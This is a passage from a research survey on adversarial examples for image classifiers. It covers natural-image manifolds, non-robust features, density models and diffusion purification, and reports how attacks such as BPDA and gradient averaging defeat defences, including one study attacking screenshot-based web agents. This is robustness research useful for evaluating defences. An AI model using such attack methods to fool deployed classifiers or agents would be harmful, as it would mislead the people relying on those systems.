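Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used pictures instead of spheres, but still generated them by a known rule. They rendered the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, shears and changes of scale. Every valid image comes from some combination of these settings, so the researchers could find the valid image closest to any adversarial example.

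For ordinary attacks, the point on the manifold closest to the attacked image was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold. The same was true for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where the manifold near each image was approximated by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

This supports the claim that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but it doesn't show that attacks are biased toward leaving it, because random noise would look almost equally perpendicular. EMNIST images have 784 dimensions, so a random change has only 50/784, or 6.4%, of its squared length inside a 50-dimensional subspace. Its distance from that subspace is therefore about 97% of its full length.

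To search along the manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed the settings of an image generator instead of the pixels:

max over ζ of ℓ(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3.

Here z is the list of settings for the original image, and dec turns settings into an image. For handwritten characters, clothes and faces, they had to learn the generator from data. They used a separate generator for each class to keep the search from turning a 5 into a real 6. They found errors on every dataset, though these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

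Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary failures to generalise. More training data made networks more robust to them but left robustness to ordinary attacks unchanged, which suggests that errors on and off the manifold have different causes. However, some images from the learned generators, such as an irregular A, were not quite valid letters.

### Moving the camera and the lights

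Computer graphics gives an exact rule for whether a more complicated picture belongs to the training distribution. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera and 11 describe each of up to four lights, and the program draws them at random from fixed ranges. Any image whose numbers are within these ranges belongs to the training distribution.

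Their search starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. It tries small random changes to the camera or the lights, keeps the most damaging and repeats the process from there:

| Network | Accuracy on random images | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
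| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For ResNet-18, the average change was 1.83% of the camera's range or 6.52% of the range for the lights.

The misclassified images break no regularity of the training images, but these errors are less surprising than the ones on the spheres. ResNet-18 gets a quarter of random images wrong, so a search near a correctly classified image has many errors to find. Less accurate networks were also easier to fool by moving the camera. The changes are small in terms of the scene but can be large in pixel values. If the dark edge of an object moves by one pixel against a bright background, the pixels it crosses change by most of the brightness range, far more than the usual limit of 8/255.

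Madan and colleagues say the errors occur because most data points are close to the true boundary between classes. They support this with a simpler experiment on random points from two cubes, with coordinates between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Networks with over 99% accuracy had errors near almost every point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions required nearly 100 times as many points, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million were too few. But in 20 dimensions the closest corners of the two cubes are 10√20 ≈ 45 apart, so the points are not close to the other class. The explanation fits the spheres much better, since they are only 0.3 apart.

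In the cube experiments, Madan and colleagues also took a robust network for the 20-dimensional task and changed one source of randomness at a time. The search succeeded for 8% of starting points with a new sample of training points, and for 99% with new initial weights. The initial weights therefore determined whether the network became robust. This resembles the ignored-direction account, although the training points here vary in all 20 dimensions.

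Madan and colleagues used a program that estimates how a real photograph from ImageNet would look from a slightly different position, and found views that ResNet-18 and CLIP misclassified. They call these views only approximately in-distribution because the program sometimes produces unnatural images.

### Unaltered photographs and altered colours

Classifiers misclassify some unaltered photographs. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021) describes ImageNet-A, a collection of "natural adversarial examples" that he built with Dan Hendrycks and others. They gathered photographs of familiar kinds of objects and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Other networks tend to get them wrong too. One cause is a misleading background, which networks may use to identify the object.

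The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, so networks clearly can fail on natural images. But any imperfect classifier misclassifies some photographs, and collecting the errors doesn't show that they lie close to correctly classified pictures. CLIP also shows that a network can do much better on ImageNet-A and still be easily fooled by small perturbations. Its developers reported in 2021 that it labelled about 77% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with under 3% for a ResNet-101.

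Colour changes are an intermediate case, because they can preserve the spatial statistics of photographs while violating their colour statistics. In 2018, Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran proposed an attack that shifts the hue and saturation of a whole picture and leaves the shapes recognisable. Shifting every hue by 120° exchanges the three colour channels. The average of red, green and blue at each pixel stays the same, so the greyscale picture keeps its edges, phases and power spectrum exactly. But a sky-blue pixel with values (0.4, 0.6, 0.9) becomes a pink (0.9, 0.4, 0.6), and green grass becomes blue.

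ColorFool, which Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2020, makes adversarial examples by dividing a picture into regions and recolouring them. It keeps people, sky, plants and water within ranges of colour that look natural, but other regions can take any colour. The resulting pictures may still be improbable. Bananas, unlike cars, come in only a few colours. A sunset that reddens the sky also reddens the objects below it, and recolouring each region separately can break this connection even if every region looks natural by itself.

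Colour can also be a useful cue to the label, but Basart shows a picture whose colours cause an error. A network confidently misclassifies the picture as a banana, and labels it correctly when the colours are changed.

None of these colour changes is small in pixel terms. In the sky example, one value changes by 0.5, about 16 times the usual limit. Only the spheres experiment has both a known distribution and errors very close to correctly classified points. The experiments with pictures show that networks make errors on natural images, but they don't show that tiny perturbations work by finding such errors.

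### Training on the attacker's labels

An image can also be improbable as a whole even though its perturbation consists of patterns found in ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the perturbations contain information about the label in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a function of the image a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label, and they call that feature non-robust if a permitted perturbation can remove or reverse the correlation.

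Ilyas and colleagues began with an ordinary network trained on photographs. For each training image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly so that the network assigned it to that class, and replaced the correct label with the target. For example, they labeled a picture of a dog "cat" if the network now classified it as a cat, although people would still see a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

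They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the new label is unrelated to the visible object. With fixed targets, each class has its own substitute, so all dogs might be relabeled as cats, and the visible object consistently predicts the wrong label.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
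| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that learned only the visible objects from the fixed-target images would do worse, because it would call every dog a cat. The new network must have learned about cats from the perturbations.

The earlier example with one coarse and one fine feature shows why this favours the small-signal account. The class averages are ±1 for the coarse feature and ±0.01 for the fine one, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. An attacker adds 0.04 to the fine feature of each negative image and relabels it positive, and does the reverse with positive images. The new positive class then has averages of −1 and 0.03, and the best classifier for these images has weights of −1 and 0.03/0.0001 = 300. This classifier has learned the coarse feature backwards, so on an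 average clean image from the true positive class that feature contributes −1 to the score. But the fine feature contributes 300 × 0.01 = 3, which makes the total 2, and the classifier gets 74% of clean images right.

Now suppose the attacker uses leftover weights in a direction where clean images never vary. The new classifier can learn to associate this direction with the new label, but every clean test image has the value 0 there. The classifier is left with only the reversed coarse feature, and its accuracy falls to 16%. Perturbations that exploit leftover weights should therefore produce below-chance accuracy with fixed targets, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.7%.

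Random targets are weaker evidence than fixed targets because robust features can leak into the training set. When the label is unrelated to the visible object, an attack that makes a dog look even slightly more like a cat creates a correlation that a new network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with ten linear features that small perturbations provably cannot reverse. A classifier using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on random targets, but 6.8% after training on fixed targets. So leakage explains part of the random-target result and apparently none of the fixed-target result.

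Another objection concerns the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh builds one by adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one. The sum predicts the label and is easy to reverse, although its fragile part carries no information. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that an attack on such a feature would change only the useless part. A network trained on fixed targets would then learn the robust part backwards and fail on clean images, as with leftover weights.

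The experiment also helps explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as expected if attacks transfer because the networks use the same faint features.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they took a randomly chosen photograph and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. A network trained normally on the adjusted images was somewhat robust. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this experiment and found limited benefit. Their network classified 42.2% of CIFAR-10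 images correctly when every pixel value could change by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They suggest that new networks can rebuild non-robust features from images designed to contain only robust ones.

For Gaussian classes, Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does to a faint signal. For small Euclidean budgets, the robust classifier divides each feature's class mean not by its variance σ² but by

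σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.01, the weight on the fine feature in the example falls from 100 to 0.9, while the weight on the coarse feature hardly changes, from 1 to 0.98. Accuracy on clean images drops from 92% to 84%, as it would if the classifier ignored the fine feature altogether.

A photograph of a dog altered to include the faint features of a cat may therefore be a very improbable image, like the earlier lion with the faint details of a library. But those features aren't meaningless, because they are real evidence of a cat in photographs of cats.

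### Perturbations that teach nothing

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of adversarial examples may exist. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more that differed only in their random initial weights. He then looked for perturbations that minimised

ℓ(f(x′), target) + average over i of ℓ(fᵢ(x′), y),

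where f is the network under attack, fᵢ are the other ten and y is the correct label. The attack has to fool one network while the others keep giving the right answer. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with these perturbations, using a limit of 8/255 per value:

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gives a new network the target label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
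| Clean accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Clean images given the substitute label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

An accuracy of 2.5% is well below chance, as expected from the example with leftover weights. The network learned to give dogs their substitute label because the visible dog was the only feature of the training images that carried over to clean photographs. Adversarial examples that exploit the peculiarities of one network therefore exist within the same limit on perturbation size as those that contain useful features.

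However, Nakkiran's attack also strengthens the evidence for the correct label, because doing so lowers the loss of the other ten networks. Its perturbations may therefore contain faint features of the original class as well as the pattern that fools the target network. A new network trained on them would then learn to associate both with the wrong label. The result shows that a network doesn't learn the target class from these perturbations, but they may still contain real features.

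Nakkiran also describes a task in which no faint feature predicts the label. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But after a ResNet-18 had memorised 10,000 training images, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, not from the initial weights or a real signal.

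Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never ruled out adversarial examples that are bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the evidence for a link between transfer and useful features, because new networks learned nothing about the target class from perturbations that didn't transfer.

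### Which kind do ordinary attacks find?

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often each kind occurs. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and ran the perturbed images through four more networks that differed from it only in their random seeds. They measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug specific to the attacked network.

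| Largest change per value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks below 0.01 | Successful attacks below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, almost every successful attack changed the other networks' outputs. With the smallest changes, between a quarter and two thirds of successful attacks were bugs, depending on the threshold. But the attack always ran for 100 steps, even if it caused an error sooner, so at 8/255 it may have caused the first error through a bug and then added useful features. The last row therefore describes what the finished perturbations contain, not necessarily what first caused the error.

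A change in training separates bugs from useful faint features more directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network towards weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it reduced the share of attacks below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5%. But manipulating the features that the networks share still took an average perturbation of Euclidean length 0.38, the same as for the ordinary network, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. At 8/255, the network got only 0.6% of images right. Removing most of the clearest bugs left the network just as vulnerable at the usual budget, which suggests that useful faint features are enough to make it vulnerable there.

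Crawford and colleagues' measure would also count shared responses unrelated to real signals as features, so the relabelling experiment is still the better evidence that the perturbations contain label information.

Researchers still disagree about what the faint features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of patterns people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful outside supervised learning, where networks learn from labelled examples. If they help only there, they carry real information about the label but describe the image poorly in general. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) claims that such features are useful in medical images too.

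Two papers from 2025, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the way networks store features. A layer with d units can represent more than d features only if some of their directions overlap, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Suppose the "cat" direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Activating each of these by 0.1 raises "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. This increase comes from the overlaps, though every feature involved may be meaningful. Such attacks should transfer between networks to the extent that the networks arrange their features similarly.

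If networks rely on faint features, those features should sometimes mislead them even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones. Such a set proves little by itself, because different networks make different errors. If an ordinary network is 95% accurate, a robust one is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the robust network will be right and the ordinary one wrong on 4.5% of the images. The paper also claims causal evidence that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks, through a mechanism it calls "Spectral–Spatial Locking". If that holds up, some errors on natural photographs have the same cause as some adversarial examples.

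## Does giving a network an explicit model of natural images make it robust?

If networks fail because they never learn p(x), the probability of an image x, then supplying a good model of p(x) should help. Researchers have used such models to reject improbable images, to clean images before classifying them, and to replace the classifier. None of these approaches can succeed unless a robust classifier for photographs is possible.

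### Data that fill very little space

The theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable, several of which *It Is All About Data* surveys, apply to data spread widely through a high-dimensional space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) analyzes what changes when the data occupy a small volume instead.

Suppose images are scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier labels all but a fraction δ of them correctly even after an attacker moves each one by any distance up to ε. Every robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside the region assigned to its class. If that region were the whole ball, removing a layer of thickness ε would leave a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume, which is less than e^(−nε). Smaller regions lose at least as large a share. So a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has all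 but δ of its probability in an exponentially small volume.

Photographs seem to meet this condition easily. For greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels, a classifier can be robust to every change of the same length as a change of 8/255 in each pixel only if a class fits into about 10^(−56) of the volume that the classifier assigns to it. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimate that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible images of this size are natural, or one in 10^4,680.

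A small volume isn't sufficient, though, because two classes could share it. Pal and colleagues define strong concentration, which also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k has a set Sₖ that contains all but δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. There is then a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ. When the sets are more than 2ε apart, this classifier gives label k to every point within ε of Sₖ.

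This doesn't contradict the inevitability theorems. One of them, for points on a sphere, puts the share of a class that has adversarial examples within ε at no less than

1 − αβ e^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

where α is the highest probability density in the class and β depends on the dimension. Squeezing the class into a smaller volume raises α until the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists under strong concentration, but they give no general method for finding it, and other theorems show that finding one can be computationally hard. They also do not prove that classes of photographs are far enough apart. The estimate of one in 10^4,680 measures how little space photographs occupy, not the distance between classes such as lions and libraries.

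### Rejecting improbable images

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested whether adversarial examples are improbable under a learned model of photographs. They used a PixelCNN, a network that works through an image in a fixed order and predicts each value from the earlier ones:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A model of natural images trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs was used to rank each new image's probability against those of N training images. If T of the training images are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). Clean test photographs had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should. Attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 systematically lowered the images' probabilities, most clearly when the attacks made larger changes.

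Song and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie in regions of low probability, where there was little training data. But random noise with the same maximum size as the adversarial changes also made images improbable, and an ordinary classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones. An image's low probability can therefore show that it was altered without being the reason the classifier mislabels it, as with the statistics used by hand-made detectors.

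A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a more basic problem. They trained Glow, a reversible network that computes the density of an image exactly, on CIFAR-10 and then measured images of house numbers from SVHN. They report the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher probability:

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
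|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension, over 3,072 dimensions, means that the model gives a typical house number a density about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A threshold on p(x) that accepts most CIFAR-10 photographs would therefore also accept house numbers. A PixelCNN, the kind of model behind PixelDefend, and a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a short code, also gave house numbers higher densities. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher densities than house numbers.

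### Likelihood and typicality

This can happen because density is probability per unit of volume. Take a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, which corresponds to a uniform grey image, yet random samples practically never fall there. They lie near a shell at a distance of √4,096 = 64 from the centre, where the density is much lower but the volume is far larger. Halving the contrast of a typical sample raises its density by a factor of e^(3 × 4,096/8), or about 10^667, even though the distribution would almost never produce such an image.

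Samples near the shell are called typical. In this example, their densities usually differ from one another by factors of around 10^20, so a test could reject images whose density is unusually high or low. The half-contrast image would fail by a wide margin. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain why the model gives unfamiliar images high densities using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log density. Smoother images with less contrast can thus get a high density for the same reason as the grey image.

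Ordinary photographs, however, don't lie on one thin shell. Guth and colleagues trained a network to compute U(y, t) = −log p(y|t), where y is an image x with added noise of variance t. Its slope with respect to the pixels has to match the noise that a good denoiser would remove. Its slope with respect to t has to match

∂U/∂t = E[ d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²) | y ],

where d is the number of pixels. This second condition keeps the total probability constant from one noise level to the next. With very strong noise the distribution is nearly Gaussian, so its scale is known, and the condition carries that scale down to clean images.

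Across 50,000 ImageNet test photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the highest probability density was about 10^14,000 times the lowest. Photographs of small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and those of dense textures had the lowest. Reducing a photograph's contrast raised its density, while changing its brightness had little effect. An entirely grey image had a higher density than any of the example photographs shown. Textured photographs still appear in datasets because there are so many more possible ones that their larger volume almost exactly offsets their lower density.

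A test that accepts all these photographs must accept densities that span 14,000 powers of ten. An attack could lower the density of a picture of a boat on calm water by a factor of 10^1,000 and still leave it far higher than that of an unaltered picture of gravel. The density is also a single number, so an attacker who keeps it constant can still change the image in all but one of thousands of directions.

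The same model complicates the idea of a natural-image manifold. Guth and colleagues measure the effective dimension around a photograph by adding noise to it, removing the noise as well as possible, and dividing the remaining squared error by t:

d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) E‖x − E[x|y]‖².

In directions where nearby photographs don't vary, the denoiser removes the noise. In other directions it can't distinguish noise from real variation, so each adds an error of about t. For noise variances from 10^(−9) to 10^(−2), some photographs had an effective dimension close to zero and others close to the full 4,096. A change of 8/255 in every pixel has a mean square of about 10^(−3), well within this range. The same faint noise may therefore move the boat photograph out of the region of natural images but keep the gravel photograph inside it.

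Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs gave nearly identical densities, so the estimates don't depend on the particular training photographs. But Guth and colleagues acknowledge that both networks could share a bias, and their agreement on photographs doesn't show that either is accurate on the images an attacker would submit.

### Moving an image to a more probable one

Comparing an attacked picture with its own neighbours avoids the problem of a moving threshold. PixelDefend does this by looking for the most probable image x* close to the input x:

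maximise p(x*) subject to |x*ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε_defend for every value.

Solving this exactly takes too much computation. Instead, the program goes through the values in order and replaces each one with the most probable value in the permitted range, which for CIFAR-10 was 16/255 above or below the original. It then gives the result to an ordinary classifier. This kind of defence is called purification.

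Purification raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack Song and colleagues tried at 8/255, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Accuracy under attack reached 70% when purification was combined with a simple form of adversarial training, compared with 32% for the best defence without purification. But these attacks targeted the classifier alone. When Song and colleagues attacked the purifier and classifier together, the gradients vanished as they passed back through the long chain of calculations, and the attack returned the original images. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find.

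When an attack fails because the gradient vanishes, other attacks may still succeed. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced a way around vanishing gradients called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the real purifier forwards, but computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. It reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

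### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models revived purification by providing much better models of photographs. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first adds Gaussian noise to the attacked image x_a:

x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z,

where z has variance 1 in every value and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t*, the amount of diffusion, increases. It then runs the diffusion model from t* back to 0 along

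dx = −½β(t) [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw.

Here β sets the rate at which the noise changes, dw is fresh random noise, and s(x, t) is the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy photographs. The score moves the image towards more probable ones. A separate, ordinary classifier then labels the result.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem holds for any two distributions, so noise also brings different classes of image, such as lions and libraries, closer together. The defence therefore works only if there is enough noise to remove the perturbation but not so much that it destroys the image's content, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains.

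The denoiser is mostly responsible for removing the perturbation, because the noise alone doesn't hide it. With α at 0.9, about the amount used on CIFAR-10, and pixel values running from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 per value, about five times the largest permitted change. But a typical attack adds up over thousands of values to a length of about 2 on this scale, while the noise along the attack's direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.32. An observer who knew that direction could detect the attack at more than six standard deviations.

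Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They improved on the best adversarially trained networks by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. To attack the whole system, they computed its gradient by solving a second differential equation, which avoided storing every denoising step in memory.

### How the reported robustness fell

Later evaluations found DiffPure much less robust. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) reviews two that put its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 46.84% and 45.83%. The first used projected gradient descent with the full gradient, averaged over many random runs of the purifier (expectation over transformation, or EOT). A third evaluation, which also controlled the purifier's random numbers, found 16.8%.

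Yuezhang and Wei ran similar comparisons themselves:

| Dataset and limit per value | Random numbers unknown, one run per gradient | Random numbers unknown, gradient averaged | Same random numbers in attack and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the best perturbations for two sets of random numbers had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, so attacking the purifier on two runs is like attacking two different networks. Averaging the attack over runs raised its similarity to the best attack on a particular run to only 0.17. On ImageNet, where the attack used BPDA, the true accuracy under attack with fixed random numbers may be even lower than measured. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that BPDA is much less effective against diffusion purifiers than against blurring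 or JPEG compression, because a diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably.

Researchers disagree about which column counts as robustness. The last column assumes an unusually strong attacker, since a real one normally can't know the random numbers. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one success, and an attack that works on 30% of runs will succeed at least once in five independent tries 83% of the time. The last column is the most relevant to whether a model of photographs helps, because the protection that disappears when the attacker knows the random numbers comes from unpredictability, not from knowledge of p(x).

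Stronger tests became more common in 2025 and 2026, but researchers have not settled on one. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences because their gradients are obscured, and cites evidence that projected gradient descent with averaging is more effective. Its own comparison uses AutoAttack with full gradients. *NADD* (2026) averages each gradient over 20 runs, and notes that this takes a lot of computation when a single purification may have hundreds of steps. An evaluator without enough compute for a thorough attack may report a high robust accuracy only because the attack was weak.

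Simple image transformations protect poorly against attacks designed to defeat them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that operate web pages from screenshots. On 60 online shop pages, an attack on the defended system lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with another simple transformation. Among the diffusion purifiers, robustness came from the overall noise level, and adapting the noise to each page did not improve it further.

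### What the model of photographs contributes

Some robustness remains when the random numbers are fixed, and Yuezhang and Wei looked for its source. They found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals, so the robustness doesn't come from restoring them. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean distance was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 afterwards, and it grew even with a sampler that adds no noise. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' theory, in which the upper bound on the final distance is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*.

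With the random numbers fixed, however, purification sends all the images near a photograph to nearly the same place. Yuezhang and Wei measured this as a compression rate,

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where f is the purifier and η a small random change. A rate of 0.2 means that a fifth of the change remains. The rate and the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 moved together:

| Steps of noise added | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, random numbers fixed |
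|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

The compression rate and the size of the smallest perturbations that fool the unprotected classifier predicted these accuracies fairly well. For 100 steps, the prediction was 26.0%. This method uses no measure of how natural the purified images look, and the statistical distance between purified and clean images had no consistent relationship with robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) points out that earlier work on diffusion purification hadn't examined realism as a separate cause.

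The compression rate also explains why so little robustness is left. An attack of length 1.08 shrinks to about 0.25, which is still longer than the 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner typically needed to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

The compression comes mainly from the learned model. Adding noise also rescales the image, but this shrinks changes by only about a tenth. The rest comes from the score, which pulls neighbouring images together. Yuezhang and Wei show how this works for Gaussian data, where a small step of size h along the score multiplies a change in a direction of variance σ² by 1 − h/σ², so changes shrink quickly in low-variance directions and hardly at all in high-variance ones.

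Purifying images with a denoiser should lower accuracy under one account of the vulnerability but not the other. If an attack exploits leftover weights in directions where photographs never vary, an ideal denoiser would remove the whole change and lose no information. If it exploits a feature that carries real evidence about the label, the denoiser can remove that evidence too. In the earlier example with one coarse and one fine feature, suppose the purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and replaces each feature with its best linear estimate. The coarse feature keeps 99.5% of its size and the fine one 2%. An attacker then has to shift the fine feature by 0.52 instead of 0.02, but accuracy on clean images falls from 92% to 84% because the purifier has also discarded the fine feature's evidence about the label.

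This Gaussian purifier uses only how much photographs vary in each direction, so for real images it amounts to a blur matched to the power spectrum. Blurring also compresses perturbations. Averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels reduces white noise to a third of its length, but attackers can respond with broader patterns. A learned model can do better than a blur because it adapts to the picture, smoothing the sky while keeping the edge of a roof. Even so, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purifiers more often smooth or redirect perturbations than restore the original response. Much of the benefit may therefore come from smoothing that requires no knowledge of particular objects or scenes.

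### Replacing the classifier

A generative classifier uses a model p(x|y) of the images in each class instead of a purifier. By Bayes' rule, the most likely label is the class y with the highest p(x|y) multiplied by the class's frequency. In 2018, Lukas Schott and colleagues built such a classifier for MNIST, called analysis by synthesis. They trained a separate generator for each digit, searched each generator for the image closest to the input, and chose the digit whose generator fit the input best. The classifier resisted several kinds of attack. Ethan Fetaya and colleagues later found that generative classifiers that were robust on MNIST were not robust at all on CIFAR-10.

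Diffusion models offer a stronger version. A model that accepts a label can try to predict the noise z in a noisy image x_t once for each possible label, and the prediction error gives an approximate log probability:

log p(x|y) ≈ constant − E[ w_t ‖z − z_θ(x_t, t, y)‖² ],

where z_θ is the model's prediction and w_t weights the noise levels. The classifier picks the label with the smallest average error. This takes many predictions for every label, so it is far slower than an ordinary classifier. Huang and colleagues cite work reporting that diffusion classifiers are robust to attacks, depend less on misleading correlations and make errors similar to people's. They also note that the leading models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training.

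Knowing p(x|y) exactly wouldn't by itself make a classifier robust. The weight of 100 on the fine feature came from the exact distributions of the two classes, so a perfect generative classifier would use the same weight and fail under the same attack. As in training with noise, the noise in a diffusion classifier can lower this weight, to about 1 at a noise variance of 0.01. A classifier that relies mainly on noisy versions of the image will ignore the fine feature, making it more robust but somewhat less accurate. However, the exact log probability also includes the lowest noise levels, where the weight on the fine feature is large again.

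Training a classifier on a diffusion model's internal activations takes less compute. Huang and colleagues tried this but did not match the robustness of adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) claims good robustness for this method without adversarial training, and examines how robustness depends on the layer and noise level.

### How a learned prior can itself be fooled

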